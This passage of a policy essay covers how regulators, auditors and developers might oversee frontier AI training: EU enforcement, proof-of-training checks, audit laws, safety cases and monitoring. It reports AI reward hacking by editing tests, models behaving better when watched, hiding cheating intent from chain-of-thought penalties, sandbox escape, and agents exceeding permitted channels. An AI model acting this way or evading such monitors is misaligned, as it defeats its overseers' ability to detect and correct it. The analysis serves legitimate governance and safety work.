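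The remedies are strongest for models that are on the market or about to reach it. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a developer to meet its documentation duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Retraining with a repaired reward might count as such a measure, though the article doesn't mention it. In urgent cases, the July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, if there is preliminary evidence of an infringement. These powers have little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

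The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access or ignores a corrective measure. It must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

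The Commission normally has five years from the infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. An investigation could therefore depend on whether the developer kept training records from several years earlier.

### The first requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them within the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers about security, independent outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The recipients are not publicly known, but reportedly include developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of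 their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked them for those summaries and for an account of how they follow copyright law.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while the lawyer Andreas Mätzler gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Arab 48 reports that the answers from the 30-odd companies, some of them Chinese, concern safety and security, which doesn't match Mondaq's division.

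Mätzler adds that the document was titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead, because a company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, such as a chatbot built on a model. When the request is about the model itself, however, Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so.

The Commission took a harder tone in September, after OpenAI's agents had used websites and communication channels that the company's rules prohibited. At a briefing on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers "to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.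 The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to *EU-Kommission* (etailment, 2026).

In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and Arab 48 stresses that a request does not establish an infringement. Public reports up to early December mention no fine, compulsory evaluation or recall under these articles. According to published accounts, neither set of requests covered optimisers, rewards or the order of training stages. The Commission can ask about these, but its first requests concerned security, monitoring, copyright and data summaries. Starting there is reasonable because a missing public summary is easy to prove, but these requests reveal little about whether the AI Office can judge a training method.

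Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, so the release date matters as well as the company.

### Who sees what

| Information | Public | Firms building on the model | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the content used for training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which models have systemic risk | Yes, on a published list | Yes | Yes |
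| Capabilities and limitations | Not required | Yes | On request |
| Training methods, design choices and objective | Not required | Not required | On request |
| Source code and weights | Not required | Not required | During an evaluation, if it requests them |

The public summary follows a template from the AI Office and has to be "sufficiently detailed". It helps authors and publishers find out whether a developer may have used their work. It doesn't cover the reward or the optimiser, so outside researchers can't use it to reconstruct how a company trained its model.

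Firms that build products on a model can complain to the European Commission if they think the developer has broken the rules. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened just before enforcement began. Because these firms use the model every day, they may notice strange behaviour early. They don't see the training documentation, so they can report the behaviour but will seldom know what caused it.

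Confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in the documents that the Commission obtains. Once formal proceedings are open, the Commission can require a developer to give a reason for keeping each document confidential and to provide a redacted version. If the developer fails to do so, the Commission can treat the information as non-confidential. It can also disclose a secret if there is an overriding interest, after giving the owner a week to object.

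Secrets might also leak through the right of defence. A company facing a fine can have outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's file, including unredacted documents from other companies. These advisers are not allowed to pass the contents to their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. Such safeguards are familiar for price lists and contracts, but an unpublished training method is harder to protect this way because an expert who has understood it will still know it when advising other clients.

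### Repeating part of the training

A confidential file is useful only if it is accurate. Testing the finished model can't fully confirm its accuracy, because testers can miss some of a model's abilities, and very different training runs can produce similar scores. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways for a developer to convince a verifier that particular data produced a particular set of weights. The general idea is called "proof of training data".

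In principle, the verifier could repeat the entire run. But a government that did this routinely would need to spend as much on computation as all the developers it audited. The proposal relies on sampling instead:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the random seed that generates the starting weights, and to the order of the data.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, after each segment of data.
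3. Afterwards, it gives the verifier a "training transcript" containing the data, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints.
4. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment and repeats the training for a few of them.

The early commitment blocks some simple frauds. Without it, a developer could claim that training started from the finished weights, leaving no training to check. It could also choose a starting point close to the final model and claim it was random, or invent a batch of data that pushes the weights in the direction it wants. A developer can commit to a file without revealing it by submitting the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents.

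To repeat segment i, the verifier loads the checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared data and arrives at a new set of weights, Ŵᵢ. It then compares these with the developer's own checkpoint Wᵢ:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

The vertical bars stand for distance. The top of the fraction is the distance between the two results, and the bottom is the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved about 100 units and the two results are 2 units apart, the error is 0.02. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen tolerance.

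If a share f of the segments is false, the probability that k random checks find at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the documented training segments are false and a verifier repeats 60 segments chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose, and the formula assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it.

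| False segments | Chance that 60 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting large lies but bad at detecting small ones. Choi and colleagues accept that an efficient verifier will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. Such a change could matter, because Meta's test with benchmark questions showed that a small amount of late training can have large effects, at least in a small model. A sensible verifier would check late stages and fine-tuning much more heavily than the long middle of pre-training.

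The tests that need little computation are useful because they can cover every segment of the training run. Models briefly "memorise" what they have just seen, so their loss on a piece of text drops right after they train on it and then drifts back up. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as the model's average loss on text held back from training minus its loss on that piece. If the developer invented a checkpoint, or recorded the data at the wrong point in training, the jump in memorisation won't appear where the record places the data.

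Choi and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small and in models from the Pythia family, whose training data and checkpoints are public. On average, memorisation peaked at the checkpoint immediately after the segment containing the data. The pattern was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million, which is encouraging for larger models. It also appeared when GPT-2 made two passes through the same data. When the researchers shuffled the data, the pattern followed the new order, as expected if recent training causes it.

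The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer secretly skipped. The threshold is the jump in memorisation that only 10% of held-back texts fall below. If the developer really trained on a segment, far fewer than 10% of its texts should fall below this threshold. If 1% do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment (1% divided by 10%). If 5% do, it may have skipped up to half.

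Choi and colleagues report that their methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those published against earlier schemes of this kind, and added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. They tested models that were small by frontier standards. Memorisation of the declared data also doesn't prove that the developer used no other data. To find undeclared data, the verifier would probably have to repeat the training segment and check whether the resulting weights differ.

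### Noise, cost and secrecy

Two runs of the same training code rarely end with exactly the same weights. Chips round numbers after each operation, so adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total, and thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. The verifier therefore has to tolerate enough error to avoid rejecting honest developers, but too much would let a dishonest developer hide a small deviation in each segment. Software can keep the additions in the same order, but it usually slows training somewhat, and the developer would have to use it from the start.

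Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the model generates much of its own training data. A tiny rounding difference can change one word in an answer, and everything after that word may differ. The verifier would do better to recalculate the rewards for the developer's saved answers and check that the declared update to the weights follows from those answers and rewards.

This check would work well against a developer that ran Run B but declared Run A's reward. Reinforcement learning made up about 8% of the computation, so 60 checks spread over the whole run would almost certainly include part of it. The false declaration would pass in segments where the model never touched its tests, because the two rewards would give identical scores. But where the model edited the tests and earned points for it, Run A's reward would give a different score and the weights would change differently.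 The check would detect the false declaration there, provided the saved answers record what the model did to the tests.

The computing and storage needed for checks depend on how finely the developer divides the run. With 1,000 segments, 60 checks repeat 6% of the training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is four days on Meta's full cluster of 16,384 chips, or about two months on 1,024. With 10,000 segments, the same number of checks repeats only 0.6%, but the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints. To restart training exactly, each checkpoint must include the optimiser's memory as well as the model's parameters. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, so at four bytes per number, one full checkpoint of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 4.9 terabytes. Storing 1,000 checkpoints takes 4.9 petabytes, and storing 10,000 takes 49 petabytes.

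Developers are likely to raise secrecy as their first objection. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier may see the data and weights and will keep them safe, and they leave the protection of trade secrets to later work. This assumption is more plausible for a European regulator than it was in 2023, because the Commission can now request weights and source code under confidentiality rules, but it is much harder to accept between rival states.

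The method is also not provably secure. Choi and colleagues present it as a first proposal and invite other researchers to attack it. The protocols in Ansari's 2026 review had no security proof either.

Even a perfect check would confirm only that the declared method produced the model. Human auditors with enough time and access would still have to judge whether that method was safe.

The AI Act doesn't require the first two steps of the protocol, so developers need not lodge hashes, fix their seeds in advance or save checkpoints at set intervals. Many save checkpoints anyway, in case a machine fails, and the Commission could ask for any they have kept. But a developer can't commit to its data order after training has finished, so a regulator that wants this kind of proof has to ask for the commitment before the run begins.

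## Auditors and evaluators inside AI developers

Old experiment logs, code reviews and chat messages contain much of the evidence on whether a training method was safe and whether the company overlooked signs that it wasn't. Little of this evidence reaches the official documentation. Someone who works in the company's offices and has an employee's access to its systems is best placed to find it.

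### What an insider can find

An insider can see the training runs that the developer discarded. Developers often train several versions of a model, test them and keep the best. Suppose a training method is flawed, so that each model it produces has only a 20% chance of passing a safety test. If the developer trains ten models and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

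1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Someone who saw only the released model and its result would conclude that the method worked, but an evaluator who also knew about the failures would suspect that the model had passed by luck. Companies are unlikely to repeat a frontier pre-training run ten times, but they can often afford to repeat fine-tuning and short stages of reinforcement learning.

A developer's documentation describes the final version of a reward, but its code repository also contains earlier versions. In Run B, the model could earn points by editing its own tests. An evaluator might find that an earlier version of the reward prevented this and that an engineer removed the protection because it slowed training, in which case the company could no longer call the gap an oversight.

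Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff can more easily learn about internal warnings. For example, an engineer may have told a manager that the model was editing its tests, and the manager may have put off the fix until the next version. Evaluators can ask about such problems in person, and staff can raise them without filing a formal complaint. Evaluators can also compare the company's stated procedure with what its teams did. If a policy promises a safety test at a certain checkpoint, they can check the logs to see whether the team skipped it to meet a deadline.

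### Auditing, evaluating and reviewing code

Laws and companies use "auditor" and "evaluator" loosely, for people who do quite different jobs.

A compliance auditor checks whether a company follows its rules. Suppose the developer of Run B requires a second engineer to approve every change to a reward. The company passes the audit if a second engineer approved each change, even if that engineer failed to notice that the tests were unguarded. Accountants and security auditors already do similar work, so this job is the easiest to staff.

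A model evaluator tests what the model does. The evaluator could give Run B's model programming tasks in which it can edit the tests, and count how often it does. This could expose the problem without access to the training code. But the model might behave better when it recognises that it is being evaluated, and no evaluator can try every situation.

A training reviewer reads the code, data and logs. The reviewer could find the unguarded reward and count how many times the model exploited it during training, but couldn't tell from the logs alone how the finished model behaves for customers. This job needs the most sensitive access, because anyone who does it properly will learn the developer's algorithmic secrets. Current American schemes also describe it less clearly than the other jobs.

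### Illinois and California

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework.

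According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a developer's framework must address cybersecurity, internal governance and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The audit can therefore cover those internal models too. The Act also sets rules on the auditor's access, on keeping records and on publishing the results. Morrison Foerster notes that employees who raise safety concerns get confidential reporting channels and protection from retaliation. An auditor may therefore not have to rely only on files the company provides.

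The main limitation is that the developer writes much of the standard it must meet. If the developer commits in its framework to a second review of every reward change, an auditor can check whether each review took place. But if it commits to reviewing only "significant" changes, it can argue that a dozen lines of code were not significant. Audits could therefore encourage developers to write vaguer frameworks, unless the state or the auditors insist on detail.

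California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 creates a further designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

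The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. An organisation may take payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. It must not depend on the company for its management or operations. The agency must have procedures for suspending organisations that misrepresent their findings, have conflicts of interest or protect data badly. Each organisation must report annually on its methods and funding, but the report need not reveal what it found at any developer.

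SB 813 explicitly states that developers don't have to undergo an audit before building or deploying a model. A developer might still want one, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm. The criteria for designating organisations concern an AI system or model "in operation", so an organisation could qualify without showing that it can review training code. California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so developers have little chance of hiring a designated organisation for their first Illinois audits.

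### Promises by the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026 and committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such "embedded" evaluators work inside the developer for a long period, so they could follow a training run as it happens and see warnings before anyone has edited the records. No statute requires either company to keep its promise or specifies what the evaluators may read.

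On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

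The Accord covers training as well as finished products. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it commits companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and to ensure that models don't hack technical systems. The outside auditor assesses whether the monitoring works. An auditor could test this by asking the company to train a small model with an unguarded reward, like the one in Run B, and checking whether its monitoring detects the problem. The Accord doesn't oblige companies to allow such a test.

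The Accord also leaves open most of what would make an audit credible. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." National Law Review observes that the Accord sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors, does not require publication of their reports and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem.

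The administration has since added some dates. Its AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), met the six companies on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
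|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

On this timetable, a company can hire its auditor a month before a minimum audit standard exists. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal safeguards. The audited companies may therefore write the standards for their auditors as well as for themselves.

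Still, a voluntary promise can have legal effects. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that such commitments can, over time, shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If a model causes harm and its developer never hired an auditor, a claimant could point to six competitors that promised to hire one.

### Government access before release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, concerns a later stage than the Accord. It creates a voluntary framework under which developers can give the federal government access to a model 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The government evaluates the model, so the developer doesn't choose or pay the evaluator. But outsiders can't judge how thorough the evaluation is. *'Baffling': White House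 won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August to share the details only with a select group of companies.

Companies may also feel less free to refuse, even though cooperation is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, points out that in June the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Seeing this would give other developers a strong reason to cooperate.

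Thirty days may be long enough to find dangerous abilities in a finished model. But the government can't learn from the model alone how many earlier versions failed the developer's own tests, or whether anyone objected to the reward used in training. A review tied to release also misses models that the company keeps for its own use. Trouble can also start during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a State Department spokesman, that the task force took its first action after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications.

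### Licensed private regulators

Dean Ball proposed a stronger role for private inspectors in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. It would oversee these bodies and could revoke their licences. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, but could lose it if they stopped meeting the standards.

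Ball argues that a private body can attract experts by paying salaries closer to those at AI companies, and can rewrite its standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. If several bodies compete, they can also try different approaches.

Competition may also push standards down, because a developer would prefer the most lenient regulator that still provides the legal protection. The government could revoke that regulator's licence, but recognising leniency requires much of the expertise that the government had delegated. Victims might also be unable to sue a developer because a careless regulator had certified it.

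California came close to giving AI developers some legal protection if private organizations certified their models. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version let the attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations could certify models and withdraw the certificates. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, a certificate would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the claimant could try to rebut. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a later version replaced this with a state commission that would have set minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The enacted law contains neither the commission nor the presumption. Leaving out the presumption is safer for victims,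 but it also gives developers much less reason to volunteer for an audit.

### What nuclear inspectors can do

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. These "resident inspectors" work on site full-time and report to the NRC. Under section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, the plant must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, and its staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The industry covers most of the cost through fees paid to the NRC, which assigns the inspectors and normally moves them to another site within seven years.

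An AI equivalent would be a government employee with a permanent desk at the developer, read access to code and logs, and the right to attend meetings without notice. The European Commission can request employee-level access to a model, but it has to set a deadline, and an informal conversation about a worrying result may be long over by then.

The comparison with nuclear inspectors fails in several ways. Every reactor has a licence with written technical limits on variables such as pressure, temperature and coolant, so an inspector can see when the operator exceeds one. Nobody has comparable limits for the rewards or data mixtures used to train AI models. Nuclear plants also change slowly, while an AI developer may change its training code many times a day. If an inspector finds a serious violation, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine the operator or shut the reactor down, whereas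 American AI developers have no operating licence that a regulator could revoke.

Secrecy also makes inspectors harder to rotate among AI developers than among nuclear plants. Moving a nuclear inspector to a new plant keeps the inspector from growing too close to the staff, and does little harm to the first plant's owner. An inspector who moved from one AI developer to another would take along knowledge of the first company's training methods. Leaving an inspector in place protects those secrets better, but makes the inspector more likely to start seeing things as the company does.

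| Scheme | Who appoints the inspector | Access | Who sees the findings | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Under rules in the Act | Developer, with some publication | Penalties if the developer broke the Act |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants an audit | By agreement | By agreement | No penalty under this law |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | By agreement | By agreement | No legal penalty |
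| White House Accord | Developer | Not specified | Independent board committee | Committee is to ensure a repair; no legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal government | The model, if the developer volunteers it | Federal government | Not public |
| Ball's proposal | Developer chooses a licensed private body | Under the body's standards | The private body | Possible loss of legal protection |
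| Nuclear plants | NRC | Same as employees, without notice | NRC, which publishes most reports | Orders, fines or shutdown |

### Whom the auditor depends on

In most of the AI schemes, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on this problem with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely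 that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

A second inspector can repeat a pollution reading far more easily than a judgement about a reward, so the gain might be smaller in AI. But the experiment suggests that SB 813's payment rule is too narrow. The rule bans fees that depend on the result of an assessment, yet a developer can still decline to rehire an auditor it found too critical. A state could remove this pressure to be lenient by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on all large developers.

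Government inspectors can also become too sympathetic to the companies they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, but in 2001 it let the plant run past the date by which NRC staff had wanted an inspection for cracks. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

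AI companies also influence the rules at an earlier stage. Khan (2026) records in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal law the day after Trump's June order, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Lawmakers can't exclude the companies because they need their technical knowledge. SB 813 is a reasonable compromise because it requires working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

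### Scarce experts and valuable secrets

Few people can read a frontier developer's training code and recognise a dangerous choice, and most of them work for frontier developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic alone took 11 weeks. Six companies now want an auditor by the end of December 2026, and the Illinois audits will add to demand in 2028. At least at first, auditors will probably do a lot of compliance auditing, which ordinary audit firms can staff, and very little review of training code.

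Governments could supply some of the missing expertise. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has resources no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and specialists in biological and nuclear defence. This is a good reason for the government to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but a weaker reason for it to review training code, because few of those specialists have trained a large model.

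AI tools could search the logs much faster than people can. But if the auditor uses the developer's model, that model may share the faults the auditor is looking for. If the auditor uses a competitor's model over the internet, the logs go to the competitor's servers. An independent model running on on-site computers avoids both problems, although it may be weaker than the system under review.

Anyone who reviews the code might leak it, even from memory. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing code to be read only on site, recording what reviewers open, and temporarily barring reviewers from working for a competitor afterwards. A long ban would make it even harder to recruit reviewers. Auditors could also do much of the compliance work without learning how the most valuable methods work, so only a few trusted reviewers would need to see those methods.

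The risk that outside reviewers will leak information is serious, but developers already accept a similar risk with their own employees, who know more than any visiting reviewer and often leave for competitors. The risk is a better reason to vet reviewers carefully and tightly control what they can take away than to keep them out.

### Access that the company can withdraw

An evaluator who works inside a company by invitation has to consider whether the company will invite them back. Anthropic dropped part of METR's assessment midway, and a company could likewise drop part of an embedded evaluator's work just when the evaluator's questions become most useful.

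A contract could make this harder by running for a fixed term, letting the evaluator disclose that access had ended, and requiring the developer to keep the relevant logs. If a large developer also wrote its promise of embedded evaluators into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, breaking the promise would violate state law. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could check for the same breach. The developer could still remove the promise, but it would have to tell the public.

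## Rules for a single training run: notice, safety cases, stop orders and deletion

Auditors and embedded evaluators study a company for months, but a model can develop dangerous behavior within a few days of a single training run. Some rules therefore apply to the run itself. They can require developers to give notice before training starts, present a safety case before it continues, halt it if something goes wrong, or delete the finished model. American legislators and regulators have tried or proposed most of these requirements, and OpenAI now applies some of them to itself.

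### Before the run starts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their current and planned training, their test results, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the weights from theft. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

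In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make these reports routine. It would have required developers to report every quarter on covered training that was under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer the Bureau's questions within 30 days. The Bureau never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Even a finished rule would have left gaps. A developer that changed its plans just after filing could have completed a run like Llama 3.1 405B's, which took about 67 days, before the next quarterly report. The EU's two-week notice period is stricter. The order also gave the government no power to refuse or change a run. It didn't list the reward used in training among the things to report, though the proposed rule would have let the Bureau ask about safety and reliability in general.

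California's SB 1047 would have gone further. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol. In the protocol, the developer had to explain how it would test for critical harms, such as mass casualties, and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether it was following the protocol. The developer had to send a copy to the state attorney general but didn't need anyone's approval to start training.

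A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, if the developer controlled them, so it did not cover weights that other people had downloaded. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for any later violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement and no list of duties to complete before training.

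### A safety case for reinforcement learning

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe. The developer makes this argument before starting the activity. Safety-critical industries have traditionally used safety cases to justify deploying a system in a particular context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, which includes designing, training and fine-tuning a model.

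OpenAI proposed safety cases for training on 28 September 2026, while its own most advanced training was on hold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company treats a full safety case as a goal. It doubts that anyone can yet make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

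The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts to the technical argument: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

Under alignment training, the developer has to show that the run won't reinforce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. In Run B, the model did this by editing its own tests. OpenAI's guidelines call for people and AI agents to check the training tasks for loopholes that allow reward hacking. They also call for graders, the programs or models that set the reward, to penalise attempts to exploit those loopholes. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which they will block the run.

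In case the model misbehaves anyway, developers contain it by running it in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to everything else. The guidelines recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandbox, because an older, weaker model might miss an escape route that the new one would find. The tests should cover every service the model could reach, including stored copies of web pages.

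Monitoring has to catch whatever gets past the other safeguards. OpenAI wants a live system that misses few harmful actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically. Catching nearly everything usually means raising many false alarms. Suppose a run produces 10 million transcripts, 100 of which show serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. A developer that paused for every alarm would stop the run about 10,000 times, so it needs further checks to separate the real alarms from the false ones.

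OpenAI had described such a system in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive AI investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computation it covers.

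The dozen lines that separated Run A from Run B would matter in a safety case, because the developer would have to explain why its reward didn't reinforce tampering. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not pre-training (where developers choose most of the data) or the use of the finished model.

OpenAI would have its own senior managers judge the safety case. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers, each with a veto. The performance reviews of the managers responsible for a run would also cover its safety case and any incident. Separate vetoes make it harder for one manager to push a run through, but every reviewer works for a company that wants the model.

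OpenAI was using safety cases by November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but no government body has a role in the process.

Outsiders will check part of the evidence. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will examine OpenAI's claim that training did not give its models an incentive to subvert their developers. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out, OpenAI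 will choose which employees Apollo can interview and can withhold information to protect intellectual property.

### What the grader may read

One of OpenAI's guidelines is that automated graders used in training should not have access to the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers. If x is the prompt, z the chain of thought and y the answer, including any actions the model takes, the reward should have the form r(x, y) instead of r(x, z, y).

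The purpose is to keep the model's reasoning useful to monitors. A model that plans to edit its tests often writes this in its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. If the grader in Run B also had access to the reasoning and deducted points whenever the model mentioned such a plan, the model could regain those points either by leaving the tests alone or by editing them without mentioning it. The optimiser would reinforce either change. In 2025, OpenAI researchers training a model on programming tasks penalised it for reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat. Under strong pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

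Hiding the chain of thought from the grader doesn't leave the reasoning untouched by training. A basic reinforcement-learning update follows

∇E[r] = E[r(x, y) ∇ log p(z, y | x)]

where ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters, and p is the probability the model gives to the reasoning and answer together. The reasoning z is missing from the reward but present in the probability, so thoughts that lead to high-scoring answers still become more common. The rule only removes the direct reward for thoughts that look good.

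The practice also takes away some of the developer's control over the model in training, because a grader that can't read the reasoning can't penalise cheating that shows up nowhere else. The developer accepts this to keep a way of watching the model.

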